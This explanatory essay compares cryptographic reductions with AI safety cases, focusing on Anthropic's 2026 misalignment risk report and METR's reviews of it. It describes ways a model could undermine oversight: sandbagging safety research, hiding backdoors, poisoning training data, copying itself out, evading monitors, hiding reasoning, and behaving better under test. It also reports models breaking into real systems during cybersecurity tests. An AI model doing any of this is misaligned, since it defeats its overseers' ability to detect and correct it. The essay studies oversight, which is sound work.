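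The reduction builds an algorithm B, which receives a box that holds either the pseudorandom function or a truly random one. B runs the language model itself, takes its random numbers from the box, and passes the text to the adversary. With the pseudorandom function, the adversary receives watermarked text. With the random function, it receives ordinary text, unless the same stretch of preceding text occurs twice and the box repeats a number. Shoup's lemma handles this kind of failure event, and the scheme makes it very unlikely by starting the watermark only after the model has made enough random choices. The adversary's advantage is at most B's advantage plus the probability of a repeat. Pseudorandom functions exist if any function is easy to compute and hard to reverse, so the assumption is about as weak as any in cryptography.

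The theorem holds for any language model, regardless of its training or goals, because the proof uses only the probabilities that the model assigns to the next bit. The debate theorems concern whether the model's answers are true, so they cannot avoid questions about its training and goals.

The watermark theorem has limits. A reply with almost no randomness, such as the name of a capital city, cannot carry a mark. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (2023), which lets anyone check for the mark, likewise assumes that each stretch of output contains enough randomness. Undetectability also does not guarantee that a watermark survives rewriting. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* defines surviving edits as a separate property with its own game, in which the adversary wins by producing text that is close to a watermarked reply but no longer passes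 the check.

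## An outside review without an agreed format: METR on Anthropic's risk report

The AI Security Institute sketched its debate safety case for a system nobody has built yet, but Anthropic has published a similar kind of argument about models its own staff already use. In August 2026, it claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of 15 July. In October, METR, a non-profit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026). Their best guess was that the claim is true, but they found the argument for it inadequate.

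### Where safety cases come from

A safety case starts with one main claim, divides it into sub-claims and attaches evidence to each. Suppose a railway company wants to show that trains on a single-track line will not collide. It might argue that the signals let only one train onto the track at a time, that automatic brakes stop any train that passes a red signal, and that inspectors find faulty equipment quickly. It would cite test records and inspection logs as evidence for these sub-claims. A reviewer has to check whether the records support the sub-claims and whether the sub-claims together establish the main claim. They don't if a maintenance vehicle can enter the line without triggering the signals.

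British nuclear regulators have required arguments of this kind for decades. After the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, a public inquiry recommended safety cases for offshore oil and gas, and regulations made them compulsory there in 1992. Railway operators followed in 1994, and safety cases are also common in air traffic control and military aviation. In these industries the operator writes the case, and someone with the authority to reject it must accept it before operations begin.

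A safety case can look thorough and still miss the danger. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, found that the aircraft's recent safety case had missed the fire risk, partly because the people compiling it assumed that an aircraft with thirty years of service must be safe. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that this is a general weakness, since people who have to show that a system is safe tend to collect evidence that it is. She wanted them to look for ways it could be unsafe. A reduction builds this in, because its author begins by supposing that an attack works.

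The idea of a safety case reached AI in 2024. That March, Joshua Clymer and three colleagues published *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, which sorted the arguments for a model's safety by type. A developer can argue, for example, that its model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, or that it would not try. The UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) took up safety cases as a research programme that summer. Its researchers and others then wrote templates, including one for arguing that a model gives little help with cyberattacks. In that template, the developer lists the ways the model might help an attacker, chooses test tasks for each, and shows that the model fails them.

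In January 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety organisation, predicted that companies would be unlikely to produce safety cases offering high assurance if very powerful AI arrived within a few years. The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from 2025, is less demanding. It asks developers to justify why a model's risks are acceptable and to state foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

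### Anthropic's argument

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk from the models of that summer was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic released the report with an internal review and one from METR. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is 186 pages long and also covers automated AI research and biological and chemical weapons. The misalignment argument covers two models, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2, which Anthropic considers slightly more capable overall. It addresses the risk that a model with wide access inside an organisation tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely.

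Anthropic lists eight pathways to such harm. A model could do safety research badly on purpose, by holding back effort in general or by sabotaging particular projects. It could help later models misbehave by hiding back doors in code or tampering with training data. It could escape supervision by copying itself to outside computers or running unnoticed inside Anthropic. It could also undermine research at other AI developers or government decisions.

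The next step is to divide misalignment into known misalignment, which Anthropic has observed, and unknown misalignment. Unknown misalignment is either *pervasive*, appearing across a wide range of situations, or *context-dependent*, appearing only in particular ones. The risk from each kind is the product of how likely it is to be present, how much harm it would do, and how likely the safeguards are to fail.

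| Kind of misalignment | Is it present? | How much harm would it do? | Would safeguards prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes | Little (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe, pervasive | Very unlikely (Claim 3) | No estimate | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe, context-dependent | Low expected harm (Claim 4) | Included in Claim 4 | Likely (Claim 5) |

Two further claims cover what the table leaves out. Claim 7 is that the list of eight pathways is sufficient, and Claim 8 is that nobody is likely to have deliberately built misalignment into a model.

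The ratings are words, so readers have to guess what probabilities they stand for. Suppose that pervasive misalignment would certainly cause a catastrophe if the safeguards failed. If "very unlikely" means 1% and "somewhat likely" means 70%, the second row contributes a risk of 0.3%. If they mean 5% and 55%, it contributes 2.25%, more than seven times as much.

Most of the argument depends on Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to undermine Anthropic's oversight without leaving evidence. Anthropic has seen no sign of severe pervasive misalignment, but that is reassuring only if a misaligned model would have left signs. In this respect, Claim 1 resembles a hardness assumption in a reduction.

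Claim 3 shows how much rests on it. It has four lines of support:

- Earlier Claude models, trained in similar ways, showed no severe pervasive misalignment.
- When Anthropic deliberately trained models to be misaligned, their misbehaviour was easy to notice.
- The training that produced Mythos 5 and Model 2 is unlikely to have caused such misalignment.
- Anthropic's audits of the models found none.

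Anthropic rates the individual lines "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and together they have to support "very unlikely". That works if the lines fail independently. Suppose a model had a 10% chance of being misaligned before any checks, and each of four checks missed a misaligned model 30% of the time. If the misses were independent, all four checks would miss it 0.8% of the time, and passing all four would reduce the chance of misalignment to about 0.09%. If a model that can fool one check can fool them all, passing all four would reduce it only to about 3%. Anthropic also became less sure of the second line after an AI agent hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

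For most harm arising inside the company, Claim 5 depends on four steps. A misaligned model would probably try more than once, some of its attempts would happen where Anthropic monitors, the monitors would notice at least one, and staff would then act in time. If monitors catch 30% of attempts, a model that makes ten independent attempts goes undetected about 3% of the time, while a model that makes only one goes undetected 70% of the time.

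Anthropic lists the main ways its argument could be wrong. The models might be better at hiding than it believes, their abilities might change suddenly as they grow, they might recognise tests and behave better in them, and context-dependent misalignment might be more harmful or harder to find than expected. The report also includes a review of the argument by Claude, the model family the report assesses.

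According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, though the company thought the evidence might still support the older rating.

### What METR concluded, and what it saw

Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was "low" mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave much less credit to the safeguards or the alignment training. Their reason is closest to Claim 1 and to the part of Claim 4 where Anthropic argues that a model would have to get many steps right to cause a catastrophe and that current models can't. Anthropic spends about nine pages on Claim 1 and 24 on Claims 3 to 6. METR's researchers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods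 would detect a higher risk. A "low" rating is weak evidence if the method would have produced it even when the risk was higher.

This resembles Shoup's verdict on RSA-OAEP, which he found secure for reasons other than those its designers had given. But Shoup had a proof, while METR had a judgement about capabilities, which its own tests show is hard to make. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June 2026. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested could solve, and the tasks were too few and too easy to put an upper limit on its abilities. With some additional information from Anthropic, METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The tests measured skill at software and research, which is only part of what a model would need to deceive its overseers.

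The October reviewers read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contains material missing from the public one. Examples in that material persuaded them that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public report cannot evaluate these examples. The reviewers had no other access, and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing. METR made only small changes in response to Anthropic's comments and did not change its conclusions.

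METR had seen more on earlier occasions. For a review in March 2026 of Anthropic's report on the model Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received five passages that the public version omits, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. But an outside reviewer can learn only what the company knows. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had missed a set of transcripts, and that staff noticed the omission only in August while collecting material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth case, from January, involving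 an early version of Opus 4.6.

Anthropic did not know about the January intrusion when METR reviewed its report on Opus 4.6 in March, so no question from METR would have revealed it. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter selected 9.2 million, Claude read those, and the search found no other cases as serious. This is a much better check than the first one, though it relies on one Claude model to judge the conduct of others. The outside review also helped regardless of what the reviewers concluded, because preparing the evidence for them exposed the gap.

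### What a referee could check

A referee for the CBC-MAC paper and a reviewer of Anthropic's report can ask the same questions, but they get very different kinds of answers.

| Question | CBC-MAC theorem | Anthropic's claim about misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as failure? | The adversary produces a valid tag for a message whose tag it has not requested | A model tampers with an organisation's systems or decisions and makes a later catastrophe more likely |
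| Which threats does the argument cover? | Every algorithm within a budget of time and queries | Eight pathways, plus a claim that the list is sufficient |
| How large is the risk? | A formula | "Low" |
| What does it assume? | The block cipher is hard to tell from a random permutation | Chiefly, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities |
| Which steps can outsiders repeat? | All of them | Some capability tests, but not the monitoring or the internal audits |

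The first row matters because a program can decide whether a tag is valid, but somebody has to judge whether a piece of bad safety research was an honest mistake and whether it made a catastrophe more likely. The list of pathways in the second row has changed between editions. Anthropic's 2025 list had nine, including leaks that sabotage the developer, which the list of eight omits. There may be good reasons for dropping that pathway. A cryptographer's definition doesn't need such a list, because the adversary may do anything the rules of the game allow.

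A reviewer of a safety case can also examine matters that a cryptography referee never sees. The forgery game doesn't model programmers, so referees accepted proofs about OAEP without asking how servers report errors, and James Manger's attack exploited those reports. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it. It also asked Anthropic to confirm an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that METR expected its assessment to depend on. METR published the checklist but could not publish the answers.

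The 2025 review comes closest to a refereeing template for such reports. METR rated each claim on whether Anthropic had supplied enough information, whether the reasoning was rigorous, and whether METR agreed. It classed its objections as minor, significant or critical. A draft of the review contained 17 minor and six significant objections. The final version contained nine minor and three significant ones, partly because Anthropic had revised its report. METR separately assessed the omissions from the public version, asking how much Anthropic had removed, whether its reasons were sound, whether the public's interest in knowing outweighed them, and whether the missing material affected any of METR's disagreements.

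A cryptography referee would make some of the same objections as METR. Anthropic had claimed that Claude Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and METR replied that Anthropic needed to specify which tasks counted as complex, perhaps by length. Anthropic had also taken the model's vulnerability to trick prompts as a sign of limited ability, and METR answered that the two are largely unrelated. More generally, METR wanted Anthropic to identify which evidence, if wrong, would change its conclusion. A reduction does this automatically, since its theorem states the assumption.

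One significant objection from METR became more pressing later. Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of bad intent. METR warned that a model might pursue a misaligned goal without writing it down, especially if training had rewarded or punished the written reasoning. In the August 2026 report, Anthropic disclosed that it had exposed its models' reasoning to such pressure. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review in Mowshowitz's newsletter, described the extent as "quite a lot". The review also listed Anthropic's disclosure of an instance in which agents with access to sensitive resources were unmonitored, which bears directly on the steps of Claim 5.

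### Arguments for and against a looser form

The main argument for leaving the format loose is that whether a particular trained model would sabotage research is an empirical question, and nobody knows how to derive the answer from a definition and an assumption. The models also change too quickly for a fixed set of claims. In October 2025 Anthropic's first claim was that Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes. By the following June, METR put the limit for Mythos 5 at projects of several weeks. These are different measurements, but a template that required the 2025 claim would have been useless within a year. Anthropic rebuilt its argument each time. It made three general claims in 2025, included sections on prior expectations and on the alignment assessment in the February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), and made eight claims in August.

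*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) goes further, arguing that talk of verifying safety cases is premature because company claims about losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" to confirm or refute. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, has since joined METR but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. She would rather have outside investigators form hypotheses about the risk, look for evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other companies could then copy what works, independent scientists could join the discussion, and readers could tell a competent evaluator from an overly friendly one. Shared standards would come later, once people agree on what the current risk is and which precautions help.

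Cotra's proposal depends on companies allowing publication. In November 2026 METR published a larger study, based on extensive internal data, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, because it might help other developers go faster. METR was free to publish its conclusions about risk and a table of the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. But much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers most need to see the original evidence in such cases.

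A fixed threshold did not produce agreement either. Anthropic's policy describes its threshold for automated research in terms of a doubling of the rate of progress before AI assistance, and Anthropic judged that its models had not reached it. In a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the policy's early warning threshold. The threshold is hard to apply because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI.

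The case against the looser form is that no agreed rule determines when an argument has failed. METR counts an objection as critical if it is likely to change the report's key conclusion, so an argument can have several serious holes and still pass if the reviewer believes the conclusion for other reasons. The October review came close to this. A cryptography referee who found a hole in a proof might still suspect that the scheme was secure, but would not count the theorem as proved. METR did reject outright Anthropic's February argument that automated research by Opus 4.6 posed very low risk. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* opens with the finding that the report does not adequately support its conclusion.

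METR cannot enforce such a finding, so SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that it does not count as oversight. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators such as METR to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges answers that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants, and that METR's people are too close to the companies. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties to a client could not audit it. The criticism is fair about METR's authority but less convincing about its reviews, since the October review was harsher on the argument than on the conclusion, and Anthropic let it appear without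 cuts.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an outside review, but when the August report came out, Mowshowitz noted that the Trust had not done so. METR has also written its own risk assessment instead of reviewing a company's argument. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), it examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same four weeks and assessed whether AI agents inside them could start operating without permission. Using the same questions for all four companies makes their answers comparable, as a common security game makes encryption schemes comparable.

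Companies also have no agreed obligations after a bad review. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports a dispute between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic. Calvin objected that the third version of the company's safety policy had abandoned a unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when the company could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.
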